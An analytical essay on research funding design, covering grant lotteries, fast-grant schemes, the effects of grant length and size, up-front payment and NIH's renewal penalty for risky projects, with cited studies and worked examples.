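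Applicants accept lotteries more readily for some grants than for others. In the New Zealand survey, 63% of 126 respondents thought a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Respondents' own results seem to have influenced their views, as 78% of winners approved compared with 44% of applicants the panel had turned down. Winners were also more likely to answer the survey, which may have inflated overall support. Freiraum applicants split almost evenly between the draw and a conventional competition. Most liked the reduced workload, but only a quarter preferred the draw for the quality of the projects it would fund.

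Applicants may find it easier to accept losing a draw than being rejected by a panel. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the British Academy's chief executive saw greater acceptance among rejected applicants. But a pure lottery gives applicants no feedback, which is one of the weaknesses identified in a comparison summarised by DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions assess research. A funder that reviews applications before the draw can at least tell applicants whether they passed the review, as New Zealand's council does by labelling those who lose its draw "fundable but not funded".

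Funders and reviewers may find a lottery harder to accept than applicants do. Casadevall and Fang's *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* (2016) calls politics a major barrier, because agencies are reluctant to admit that their experts cannot reliably rank proposals. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide for institutions reforming how they assess research, warns that reviewers may see a draw as a personal failure. It advises funders to start with small grants and publish the procedure. The Swiss foundation goes further and draws its lots in public from a glass jar.

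Lotteries also create new ways to cheat. When an entry takes a few hours and every entry has the same odds, a research group can improve its chances by submitting several. The Freiraum scheme excluded identical or very similar entries from the same group before the draw. That check will get harder as AI makes it easy to reword one idea many times, so a limit of one entry per person would probably work better. In a threshold draw, applicants might do just enough to pass. New Zealand shows little sign of this, as 75% of respondents said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent and 16% said they spent less. These answers are reassuring about quality, but they also mean that a lottery after review saves applicants little work. Reviewers can game a draw too. If one extra point would get a friend's proposal into the draw, a reviewer has a strong incentive to score it generously. Odds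 that rise gradually with the score would reduce that temptation.

The most serious drawback of a lottery is that it ignores information reviewers have. Among the rejected conference papers that Wang studied, choosing by the panel's mean score beat a lottery by 6.6 citation percentile points when there was room for 10% more papers. The advantage rose to 10.7 points when there was room for only 1% more, because the conference could take only the best of them. A funder therefore loses most by holding a lottery among everyone it rejected when it has only a few extra awards to give.

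These figures overstate the loss from a well-designed lottery, because Wang's benchmark draws from all rejected papers, including very poor ones. Funders usually exclude weak proposals first, and when the remaining scores are close, they are a poor guide to which project will do better. At the Volkswagen Foundation, 60% of the projects chosen by the jury led to publications, the same share as for those chosen by lottery. But the foundation funded only 183 projects, some of them before the lottery began, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Publishing anything is also a low bar. None of this evidence can show whether a lottery finds more of the rare successes that Avin's argument is about. A lottery does, however, give the funder a fair comparison group for measuring what its grants achieve.

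## Deciding quickly

Drawing lots takes minutes, but a funder that reviews proposals first may need most of a year before it can hold the draw. NIH tells applicants to expect a decision 200 to 600 days after they apply. Reviewers spend little of that time reading, so a funder can decide much sooner without asking them to read faster.

### Where the months go

A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) breaks down the delay at NIH. Review committees usually meet three times a year, and an application waits about four months for its first review. An advisory council then reviews it again, bringing the total to roughly a year. Before applying, a scientist with a new idea also waits two months on average for the next deadline, if the three deadlines are evenly spaced. FAS estimates that monthly meetings could cut the wait for the R21, a small NIH grant for exploratory work,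 from at least nine months to two or three.

Outside reviewers add to the delay because they fit the work around their own jobs, for little or no pay, and the slowest of them holds up the rest. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) describes an exception. NIH's RADx-Tech programme for makers of COVID-19 tests used outside panels but took only 35 days on average to fund a successful application. Its reviewers, many of them from industry, donated 40-hour weeks and helped applicants fill in missing information. Few funders could count on that much help from reviewers in normal times.

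A fast scheme may drop the fixed deadline, the long form, the outside reviewers, the panel meeting or the second review. The meeting is probably the easiest to drop, since discussion did not increase agreement between separate panels in the Wisconsin and Finnish experiments.

### Quick decisions and short awards

Many funders combine quick decisions with short awards, but they don't have to. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that grew partly out of a fast-grant programme, funds scientists for renewable eight-year terms. By contrast, R21 applicants wait about as long as they would for an R01 and get less than half the money and time.

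Slow decisions can exclude projects that can't wait for the money, but the length of the award affects what researchers do once they have it. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and longer or larger grants made researchers in general less concerned with speed. A funder that decides quickly but makes one-year awards may therefore keep its grantees in a hurry, because of the short awards rather than the quick decisions.

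A short application window, by contrast, rushes the applicants rather than the funder. *Too Fast to Think?*, a critique of UKRI's hurried calls, suggests small early grants to give researchers time to think and organise before larger calls open.

### Fast Grants

In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, learned that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could use existing grants for COVID-19 research. With the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, they launched Fast Grants about ten days after having the idea. They promised a form that took under 30 minutes, a decision within 48 hours and payment a few days later. Awards ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research programme and already be working on COVID-19. According to University of Utah Health's *Fast Grants* (2020), the project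 also had to be able to help within six months.

In a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, the founders say they expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week. Twenty scientists, mostly early in their careers, reviewed them. At least three reviewers read each winning application, but only one or two had to be enthusiastic about it. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that the first round made 127 awards worth about $21 million. Overall, the programme received more than 6,000 applications and made over 260 awards from a fund of more than $50 million. Only about 4% of applications succeeded, well below NIH's 13% in fiscal 2025, but applying took only half an hour.

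Decisions in later rounds took up to two weeks because reviewers wanted to examine earlier results more closely. Some early decisions also missed the 48-hour target. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) describes a Toronto paediatrician who applied on 6 April 2020, heard back on 16 April and had the money on 20 April.

Fast Grants supported a Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. It also supported a trial that found that fluvoxamine, a widely available antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. The founders accept that many other grants seem to have produced nothing useful and that the programme did not speed up vaccines. Few of the American drug trials they funded went ahead, mostly because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them, a delay that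 quick funding decisions cannot shorten.

The founders later surveyed the winners. Of those who replied, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Fifty-seven percent spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications. If they could spend their existing funding freely, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot", 62% would work outside their usual field and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

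Winners know how they spend their time and whether other funders kept them waiting, so their answers are fair evidence that good laboratories were short of money for COVID-19 work in 2020. But they can only guess what they would have done without the grant, and gratitude may bias their answers. The founders think most winners might have found the money eventually. A survey of rejected applicants would help check the 64% figure, which would be too high if half of the similar projects that Fast Grants turned down went ahead anyway. The founders do not report how many winners replied.

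The 78% figure concerns freedom to spend, not speed. A funder that decided in two days but tied the money to a fixed plan would not address that complaint. The respondents had also all chosen to apply to an unusual programme, so they may be more impatient with ordinary funders than their colleagues are.

### Small awards without outside review

The National Science Foundation had let its staff make small awards without outside review for 30 years before the pandemic. From 1990 to 2006, programme officers could approve Small Grants for Exploratory Research based on a few pages. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) counts 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million in total, an average of under $60,000 each. Most paid for exploratory work. Others paid researchers to collect data before it disappeared, and 220 awards had Hurricane Katrina in the title.

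In 2005 NSF funded 76% of these proposals, more than three times its rate for reviewed ones. That rate understates how selective the officers were, because most applicants spoke to an officer before submitting.

Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the awards to transformative results, such as new fields of research. The National Academies had suggested that about 3% of research projects might produce such results. One award paid for early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, which led to a new approach to rapid sequencing. Of the grantees known to have later submitted an ordinary NSF or other proposal, 73% had won funding. These results are encouraging, but the evaluation had no comparison group and relied partly on grantees and officers to identify successes. Wagner and Alexander read the high success rate as a sign that officers were still too cautious, but it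 could also mean that officers chose well or that the definition of "transformative" was generous.

Officers could have spent up to 5% of NSF's budget this way, but a 2001 review put the share at about 0.6%. NSF later replaced the scheme with RAPID grants of up to $200,000 for urgent work and EAGER grants of up to $300,000 for early ideas. Lang (2024) reports in *Micro-ARPAs* that together they received about 2% of NSF's grant money in 2013 and barely 1% in recent years. Asparouhova (2023) reports in *Early stage funding markets for science* that RAPID spending rose from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020, but even then the two schemes' combined share stayed below 3%.

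Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward officers for taking risks. Lang, drawing on conversations with officers, thinks that small awards lose out to large ones with higher stakes. The workload alone could explain a lot. An officer with $10 million can make 20 awards of $500,000 or 200 awards of $50,000. Even if each small award takes only a fifth as much work, the 200 take twice as much work in total. The 5% was also only a limit. NSF has no budget target for potentially transformative research, so an officer could make no small awards without missing a target.

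The pandemic showed how much faster staff review can be than outside review. NSF used staff review for nearly all of its 800 or so pandemic awards. It called for COVID-19 proposals in April 2020, and its awards peaked in May. NIH had been accepting proposals since February, but its pandemic awards peaked in September. IFP attributes much of the difference to the law, which requires NIH to seek outside review for most awards. NIH still spent about ten times as much as NSF on the pandemic that year. NSF's awards helped pay for the Johns Hopkins dashboard that tracked cases worldwide, but IFP concedes that a few successes cannot prove that quality held up.

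### Fast schemes after the pandemic

Impetus Grants, launched in 2021, applied the model to research on ageing, where a few months' delay matters less than in a pandemic. Applicants wrote no more than two pages and received a decision within about a month. Several winners posted preprints less than a year after applying, though this is stronger evidence that they worked quickly than that their work was important.

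The Experiment Foundation makes even smaller grants. Lang (2024) counts about 250 in three years, mostly under $10,000, in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*. A few dozen "science angels", many of them scientists, choose the projects. Lang, who runs the foundation, was the only staff member doing this work, and did it half time. Some funders of AI alignment research have also adopted fast grants.

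Winners of small, fast grants usually need a larger conventional grant to continue, so a conventional panel usually still decides whether their projects go on. A quick award can help them get the larger grant, because it pays for the preliminary data that these panels want. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, could not spend his cancer funding on COVID-19. With a Fast Grant, his team began turning its cancer-fighting viruses into a vaccine, and the early data helped it win a major grant from Canada's health research agency.

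### What speed selects for

The founders of Fast Grants estimate that each of the 20 reviewers worked 20 to 40 hours. That is 400 to 800 hours in total for more than 6,000 applications, or between four and eight minutes each. This is enough time to recognise a good laboratory with an obvious next experiment, but hardly enough to check an unfamiliar method or find out whether a stranger is competent.

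Quick decisions therefore favour applicants whose record a reviewer can check at once. A large share of Fast Grants went to scientists at the top twenty institutions, although reviewers gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution. The founders had hoped to find good work elsewhere. Reviewers may have trusted famous names, or scientists at those universities may have applied more often or had better projects. Comparing success rates by institution would help separate these explanations.

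Fast schemes also favour work that is ready to start. A team that must first hire people gains less from a quick answer than one that has its equipment, staff and permits in place and can use the money next week. Fast schemes favour small requests too, because an officer who decides alone has less to lose from a $50,000 mistake than from a $2 million one.

Other rules can strengthen these effects. Fast Grants excluded postdocs because it accepted applications only from heads of laboratories, not because it decided quickly. A funder could decide in two weeks and still accept beginners if it asked for a prototype or early results that reviewers could check quickly.

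It is less clear whether speed favours bold ideas. A quarter of the NSF grantees surveyed said an important reason they chose a small exploratory grant was that a panel might find their idea too risky, new, controversial or unorthodox. Staff-only review therefore seems to attract some bold proposals that researchers would not otherwise submit. But a hurried reviewer may prefer familiar ideas. Many fast schemes try to prevent this by letting one enthusiastic reviewer get a proposal funded, but Wang's study of conference papers found little value in support from a single reviewer.

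### Objections to fast funding

In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that Fast Grants worked in the pandemic but argue that wide use of the model would harm transparency and equity. They also doubt that it would make science more creative or efficient. The worry about equity is reasonable, given where the Fast Grants money went. Conventional review also favours well-connected applicants in some settings, but its rules and records at least make this bias easier to detect. A fast funder could publish who applied, who won and who reviewed them without slowing any decision.

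Critics also worry that a hurried reviewer will miss a badly designed study. The founders of Fast Grants doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their choices, but they did not test this. FAS cites literature reviews that found that shorter, simpler applications barely change funding decisions. This is better evidence for shortening applications than for reviewing them in a few minutes. IFP argues that in a crisis a funder's success depends on its few biggest wins, so weeding out poor projects matters less. This argument is persuasive for cheap laboratory work, but less so for a clinical trial, where a poor design can harm patients or mislead doctors.

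In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomes the new schemes but says that efforts to improve science have mostly lacked good evidence on whether they work. Supporters of slow review also lack good evidence. FAS cites a 2007 literature review that found no studies directly measuring how grant review affects research quality.

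### Which projects to decide quickly

Slow review is worth the wait if

G > mL,

where G is the value a funder gains by choosing better, m is the number of extra months and L is the value a project loses each month. Suppose a study of flood damage loses all its value within a month because the evidence washes away. No improvement in selection could justify a ten-month wait. A five-year study of ageing might lose only 0.5% of its value a month, or 5% over the ten months. If careful review raised the expected value of the funded projects by 10%, the funder should take its time.

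The fast route therefore suits collecting data that may soon be lost, urgently replicating doubtful results, and running cheap first tests of an idea. Large trials, expensive equipment, long awards and potentially dangerous experiments need slower review, because mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. UKRI (2023) describes a similar division in its pandemic funding. After its rolling COVID-19 call closed in December 2020, it kept a fast track for time-sensitive and exceptional proposals and sent others through its normal routes or focused calls.

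A funder can also use both speeds for the same project by making a quick pilot grant and then doing a full review before the larger award. The full review has to start well before the pilot ends, because a team that finishes a one-year pilot and then waits another year for a decision may have to let its staff go.

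## Setting the length and size of grants

After choosing its projects, a funder has to decide how many years to fund them and how much to give. Myers and Tham report that the median grant at major American research universities is $300,000 over three years, and that grants longer than six years are very rare. Some funders think this is too short. When the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) moved from five-year to seven-year appointments, it argued that stable support for researchers "allows them to take more risk", a claim that Myers and Tham quote and set out to test.

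### Why exploring takes patience

The usual argument for long awards comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). Suppose a researcher has two periods of work ahead of her and a known method that succeeds half the time. She could instead try an untested method, which she thinks has a 40% chance of working the first time. If it works, she raises her estimate of its chance of working again to 90%. If it fails, she goes back to the known method.

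Using the known method twice gives one expected success. Trying the untested one first gives

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06.

Exploring is better overall, although it makes failure in the first period more likely. In general, if p is the known method's chance of success, e the untested method's chance at first, and q its chance after one success, exploring pays when

e ≥ p / (1 + q − p).

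With these numbers, the untested method is worth trying if its first chance is at least 36%.

The funder sees results but not which method the researcher used. It therefore has to reward the results that exploring makes more likely.

| Result in each period | Known method twice | Untested method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 36% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 4% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 30% |
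| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |

A success followed by a failure almost always comes from the known method, so a funder that rewards early success on its own pays researchers to play safe. In this example, Manso's best contract pays only for success in the second period, whatever happened in the first. The late reward is needed because a researcher who does no work also fails early, so a funder that only tolerated early failure would be paying for idleness. If the untested method is so unlikely to work at first that an early failure is better evidence of exploring than two successes are, the best contract also pays a bonus for early failure.

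A series of one-period contracts cannot do this as cheaply, and sometimes cannot do it at all. A funder that sees only one result encourages the known method if it pays for success, and idleness if it pays for failure. Threatening to end the funding after a failure discourages idleness, but it also favors the known method, which gives the researcher a 50% chance of keeping her funding, compared with 40% for the untested one. She also needs prompt feedback, since she cannot switch back to the known method after a failure she doesn't know about.

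In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated business for 20 periods. Some received a fixed wage, and others received half the profits from all 20 periods. A third group received half the profits from only the last ten, so early failures didn't reduce their pay. The third group innovated more and performed better than the other two.

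Manso had company managers and employees in mind, and his model fits grants imperfectly. A grant is mostly a research budget, and the reward for late success is usually renewal or reputation, which the funder only partly controls. The model also allows only success or failure in each period. If an untested method could produce a spectacular early success, rewarding that success might also encourage exploration.

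### Howard Hughes investigators and R01 holders

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among American life scientists by comparing investigators funded by HHMI with similar scientists who depended on NIH. HHMI's terms at the time came close to Manso's best contract.

| Term | NIH's R01 | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to five years | Usually five years at first |
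| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| Evidence the scientist submits | A detailed project and a long list of achievements | Five papers and a short plan |
| Length of review | At least three months | Six weeks |
| Feedback | Written critiques of varying quality | Detailed comments from leading scientists, and annual meetings |
| After a refusal to renew | Funding stops | Two more years of funding to wind down |
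| What the money is for | A particular project | The scientist's work in general |

HHMI investigators published a median of 25 papers in their first five years, so the limit of five papers meant that the other 20 did not count. The first review was also more lenient than the second. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% at the second, and a scientist's recent papers predicted the result of the second review but not the first.

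The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The HHMI scientists already averaged 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% when they were appointed, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding, sex, career stage and type of laboratory. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, and compared how much each group's output changed.

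By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by 39%. It raised the number of papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by about 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper. An increase in both hits and flops is consistent with scientists taking bigger risks.

The evidence on flops is weaker than it looks, because scientists who publish more papers will also publish more bad ones. HHMI investigators published about 25% more papers and 31–37% more flops in the estimates that weight both outcomes the same way, so the share of papers that flopped rose only slightly. They did not clearly publish more papers that fell in their field's bottom quarter by citations. However, abandoned projects may never produce a paper, so the study could have missed the worst failures.

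Changes in what the scientists studied also suggest exploration. HHMI investigators reused fewer of their earlier subject keywords than the prize winners did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The keywords were newer too, but only slightly.

The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five. A funder that judged the HHMI scientists after three years would have seen almost no benefit.

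### What else could explain the gap

HHMI investigators had more money. Their awards were worth roughly $1 million a year, according to Nintil, a blog that examines research on science funding, while an R01 averaged $225,000 in direct costs in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Extra money could easily explain why HHMI investigators published 39% more papers. It less obviously explains why they changed subjects, though a richer laboratory can also afford to try more things.

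Prestige seems to matter less. If the HHMI name alone attracted citations, papers that a scientist had published before the appointment should have gained them too. A separate study by Azoulay and two colleagues found that citations to these earlier papers rose only modestly.

Selection is harder to rule out, because HHMI's judges read the candidates' plans closely and may have recognised scientists who were about to do bolder work anyway. Nintil points out that the factors in the study explain only about 16% of the variation in who received an appointment. It compares the problem to picking investment managers by past returns, where some successful managers are skilled and others have been lucky, and the lucky ones will do worse later. If HHMI could tell the two apart and the statistical matching could not, the comparison group of prize winners would fall behind even if the appointment had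 no effect. That group's output of highly cited papers did decline.

Nintil also notes that a simpler method cuts the estimated gain in top-1% papers from 96% to about 44%, and suggests that the larger estimate is more vulnerable to earlier trends. But Azoulay and colleagues chose the more complex method because HHMI scientists were already improving faster before their appointment, which the simpler method ignores. Neither method can correct for promise that only the judges could see. The study is good evidence that HHMI scientists went on to do more exceptional work, and moderate evidence that the appointment caused some of it.

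Even if the appointment caused the whole difference, its length might not be the reason. HHMI investigators also received more money, more freedom, better feedback and a more gradual end to funding if they weren't renewed. Their first terms varied from three to seven years, but the length depended on academic rank, so comparing them wouldn't separate the effect of length from that of seniority. The contrast in length may also be smaller than it seems. The study treats three years as the typical length of an R01, but Nintil finds that fewer than 10% of R01s were that short, even around the time the study appeared.

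The NIH Director's Pioneer Award gives another reason to doubt that length is the main cause. It pays a scientist about $700,000 a year to pursue a broad programme, but only for five years, no longer than many R01s. In an evaluation summarised by Nintil, experts rated the best papers of 35 early winners well above those of matched R01 holders and only somewhat below those of HHMI investigators. Selection may explain this too, because the winners were stronger than the finalists who lost. If the award itself helped, it must have done so through money, freedom or prestige, since the winners got no extra time.

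### Funding people and funding projects

HHMI describes its approach as funding "people, not projects". The two-period example shows why freedom to switch matters. If the funder makes the researcher use one method for both periods, the untested method gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 expected successes, because she has to continue with it even after a failure. The known method gives 1, so she proposes that. If she can change course, exploring gives 1.06, so it is the better choice. Azoulay and colleagues prove more generally that freedom to switch never discourages exploring and sometimes makes it worthwhile.

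The example also shows that a longer grant does not make the untested method more attractive if the researcher has to follow a fixed plan for both periods. A funder could get more exploration from a five-year grant that lets the researcher change direction than from a seven-year grant with binding milestones.

In practice, project grants leave scientists some freedom. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi spent most of his effort on the third project. By 1984 it had worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared the Nobel Prize in 2007. The grant let him take the risk, but by his own account his NIH funding would have ended abruptly without strong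 results in time.

Schemes that fund people also consider their plans, and some HHMI investigators also hold R01s. Nintil therefore treats the difference between funding people and funding projects as a matter of degree, and guesses that about 70% of HHMI's decision depends on the person. The more a funder relies on judging the person, the more it needs personal contacts like those Rockefeller's officers kept up, which favour researchers the funder can already reach. A written project gives the funder some basis for judging applicants it doesn't know.

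### What professors would do with more time

Myers and Tham's survey isolates the effect of grant length. They presented 4,175 professors from all major fields with a hypothetical grant that could be spent on any research. The grant ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and lasted two to ten years. The professors chose the two most important changes it would let them make from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger existing projects, or more accurate results.

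Doubling a grant's length reduced the share who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. It made almost no difference to the share who chose riskier projects, which was already 53%. But its effect on this second share was about seven points higher for tenured professors than for untenured ones. An untenured professor who will face a tenure decision in three years may gain little from a grant that lasts eight years. Funders usually consider smaller changes, and Myers and Tham estimate that making a grant 15–30% longer or larger would change the share choosing any of these options by only one or two points.

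In a second exercise, the professors compared a shorter grant of a stated amount with a longer one, and said how much the longer one would have to pay to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham describe the answers with the formula

value = A^0.77 × D^0.23,

where A is the total amount and D the length in years. A 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in time. At the average grant in the exercise, about $780,000, professors would give up only $57,000 for another year.

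One NIH institute offered such a trade in 2015 with its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award. Recipients got about 30% more time and 10–20% less total money than they would have had from ordinary grants. By the formula, the average professor would value these terms 2–11% less than the ordinary ones, though the formula leaves out the award's greater flexibility. Scientists' reactions were mixed, and some feared they would have to lay off staff.

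Trading money for time also affects who applies. Professors who avoid risk, do cheaper research or have trouble raising money elsewhere valued time more. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants to encourage risk could therefore attract more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham think such effects on who applies probably matter more than changes in what the winners do.

### Reconciling the two studies

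The HHMI study found large differences and the survey found small ones, but HHMI changed nearly every term of a scientist's funding, while the survey varied only the amount and length. HHMI investigators could also expect a lenient first review and a gradual end to their support, and professors in the survey had no reason to expect either from a hypothetical grant. If researchers avoid risky projects because they fear the review at the end, postponing that review by two years may change little.

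The two groups of researchers also differed. Most HHMI appointees were elite biologists close to a tenure decision, while the survey included historians and engineers, some of whom need little money. Only 3.3% of the professors invited to the survey completed it, although Myers and Tham found that respondents resembled nonrespondents in funding and publications.

The survey assigned grants at random, so selection cannot explain its results, but people may not know what they would do with a grant they have never held. The HHMI study recorded what scientists published, but could not fully separate the effect of the award from differences in the scientists who won it. Together, the studies reasonably support offering secure, flexible funding to strong scientists, but they give little reason to expect a big change from adding a year or two to an ordinary grant.

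### Larger grants or more of them

In the survey, larger grants led professors to expand their existing work. Increasing the grant from $100,000 to $2 million raised the share who chose larger existing projects by about eight percentage points and lowered the share who chose new directions by about five. The decline in new directions is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

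Myers and Tham suggest that new projects may depend on hard-to-find people, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A professor can spend a little money trying an idea, but cannot quickly spend $2 million on it. But the survey doesn't show that larger grants reduce the total amount of new work. Respondents had to pick two changes, and a professor with $2 million might expand an old project and still spend more on new ideas than a colleague with $100,000.

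This supports starting with small grants and enlarging those that go well. Carnehl and colleagues also emphasise that funding in stages uses money well. But stages can undo the tolerance that Manso's model calls for. If a disappointing first stage always ends the funding, researchers will choose safe work for that stage. Nintil makes a similar objection to a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly dropping the weak ones. The model takes the supply of projects as given, but researchers may not propose slow, ambitious work to a funder known for stopping early.

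The Pioneer Award provides some evidence on whether to concentrate money on a few people. Its evaluators compared the winners with sets of randomly chosen R01s that cost the same in total. The R01s produced about twice as many papers, and most of the sets also received more citations. The Pioneers' most cited papers did better than those from the random R01s, but Nintil notes that the evaluation does not report this result per dollar. A funder that wants the most papers or citations should therefore spread its money. The evidence does not settle whether a funder that cares mainly about rare breakthroughs should do the same.

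Some of the research that a concentrated award pays for would happen without it. Among applicants who did not win a Pioneer Award, 80% pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway, and 24% pursued all of it. Azoulay and colleagues also cite Jacob and Lefgren's finding that extra R01 money had little effect on citations. That estimate comes from applicants near NIH's funding line, so it may not hold for the elite scientists HHMI appoints.

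Longer grants reduce the number of openings even if the yearly payment stays the same. Suppose each of the invented programme's $250,000 awards pays $50,000 a year for five years. The $10 million budget then supports 200 researchers at a time and makes 40 new awards a year. If the programme extends its awards to seven years, it still supports 200 researchers but can make only about 29 new awards a year. With 400 applications, the success rate falls from 10% to 7%. Applications might also fall, because researchers would need to apply less often, but there would be fewer openings for newcomers each year.

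### Paying for several years at once

Funders can pay for a five-year grant in yearly instalments or all at once. Over the long run, both methods allow the same number of new awards from the same budget. The difficulty comes when a funder switches, because it still owes instalments on its old grants while it pays the full cost of new ones. For the invented programme, the switch would look like this:

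| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 million | $2 million | 8 |
| 2 | $6 million | $4 million | 16 |
| 3 | $4 million | $6 million | 24 |
| 4 | $2 million | $8 million | 32 |
| 5 | None | $10 million | 40 |

In the first year of paying new grants fully up front, the success rate drops from 10% to 2%, although the budget has not changed. Over four years, the programme makes 80 awards instead of 160. The number of researchers it supports falls from 200 to 120 and does not fully recover until the ninth year. If the programme pays only half of its new-grant money up front, it makes 24 awards in the first year instead of 8.

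NIH has paid for more of its multi-year grants up front since 2025, and its overall success rate fell sharply in fiscal 2025. Some fall was to be expected, because paying up front leaves less money for other new grants during the transition. But success rates also depend on the budget and the number of applications, so the switch may not account for the whole drop. A scientist who needs a first grant during the transition may leave research before the number of awards recovers.

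Up-front payment helps risky work because a later budget cut or change of priorities is less likely to interrupt the project. It also makes the funder's promise of patience more believable, which Manso's model treats as essential. But the funder then finds it harder to stop a failing project and recover the money, as ARPA-E's directors can. A funder could provide much of the same security by paying in instalments and promising in advance to stop a project only for misconduct or inactivity, not for disappointing results, though a budget cut the next year could still force it to break that promise.

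## Deciding whose grants are renewed

When a grant ends, most researchers need another award to keep their teams together. Researchers who already hold a grant have a large advantage over newcomers. In 2015, NIH funded 16% of applications for new R01-type grants, while 36% of the existing R01s in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data won renewal.

### Why renewal can matter more than the first award

A researcher must win a first grant only once, but she may need a renewal every four or five years for the rest of her career. If renewal panels prefer one kind of work, that preference affects her each time she applies.

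Renewal panels judge results as well as plans. When two researchers first apply, one with a bold project and one with a safe one, a panel has only their plans to compare. Four years later, the safe project may have produced eight papers and the bold one a method that almost works. The R01s that NIH renewed had produced 8.1 papers on average, compared with 7.0 for those that ended. The renewed grants' papers also received more citations in the long run, 663 against 422.

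Results that come after the renewal decision can't help a researcher win it. To avoid a gap in funding, a researcher with a four-year grant has to apply for renewal about a year before it ends, so the panel sees roughly three years of work. That is too little time for a lead like the Howard Hughes investigators' to show. About 21% of the papers that credit an R01 appear more than a year after the funding stops.

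A researcher who expects such a review may drop a risky experiment in her first year, and the funder's records won't show it.

### The penalty for risky work at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt could not read the renewal proposals for the 103,164 R01 cycles they studied, so they inferred each project's risk from the papers it had produced in the cycle just ended. Two of their four risk measures use the subject keywords that professional indexers assign to biomedical papers. The table shows, in percentage points, how renewal rates for the safest and riskiest tenths of grants differed from the rate for the grants in between.

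| Measure of risk | What it captures | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the citation percentiles of the grant's best and worst papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Whether later work cites a paper without citing the sources it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs the investigator had not used in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
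| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that appear in no other grant from the same committee, institute and year | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

These estimates control for the investigator's age, sex, citations and earlier NIH funding, and for the institution, year and review committee. The gaps are large compared with the overall renewal rate of 45%. They persist, though some shrink, when Azoulay and Greenblatt also control for how many papers the grant produced and where they appeared.

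On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from the safest grants doing unusually well, and for disruption the share is 80%. A researcher who takes even moderate risks therefore gives up much of the advantage of playing safe. The most disruptive grants, however, did better than those just below them, perhaps because panels could already see that the work was important.

The penalty appeared across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over time. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that it shrank at a grant's second or third renewal. Renewal rates were lower even for investigators who carried out a change of direction that an earlier panel had approved and NIH had funded.

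Novel work did better at renewal, and its advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the past three years. A project can score highly on this measure by applying a fashionable new technique to a question it will almost certainly answer. NIH panels may therefore have welcomed new ideas while avoiding projects that might not succeed.

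On most measures, investigators on their first R01 faced a larger penalty for risk than established ones. Members of the US National Academies seemed to face a smaller penalty, but there were too few to estimate this precisely. A newer abstract by Azoulay and Greenblatt states the larger penalty for new investigators more confidently than a larger penalty for novel research.

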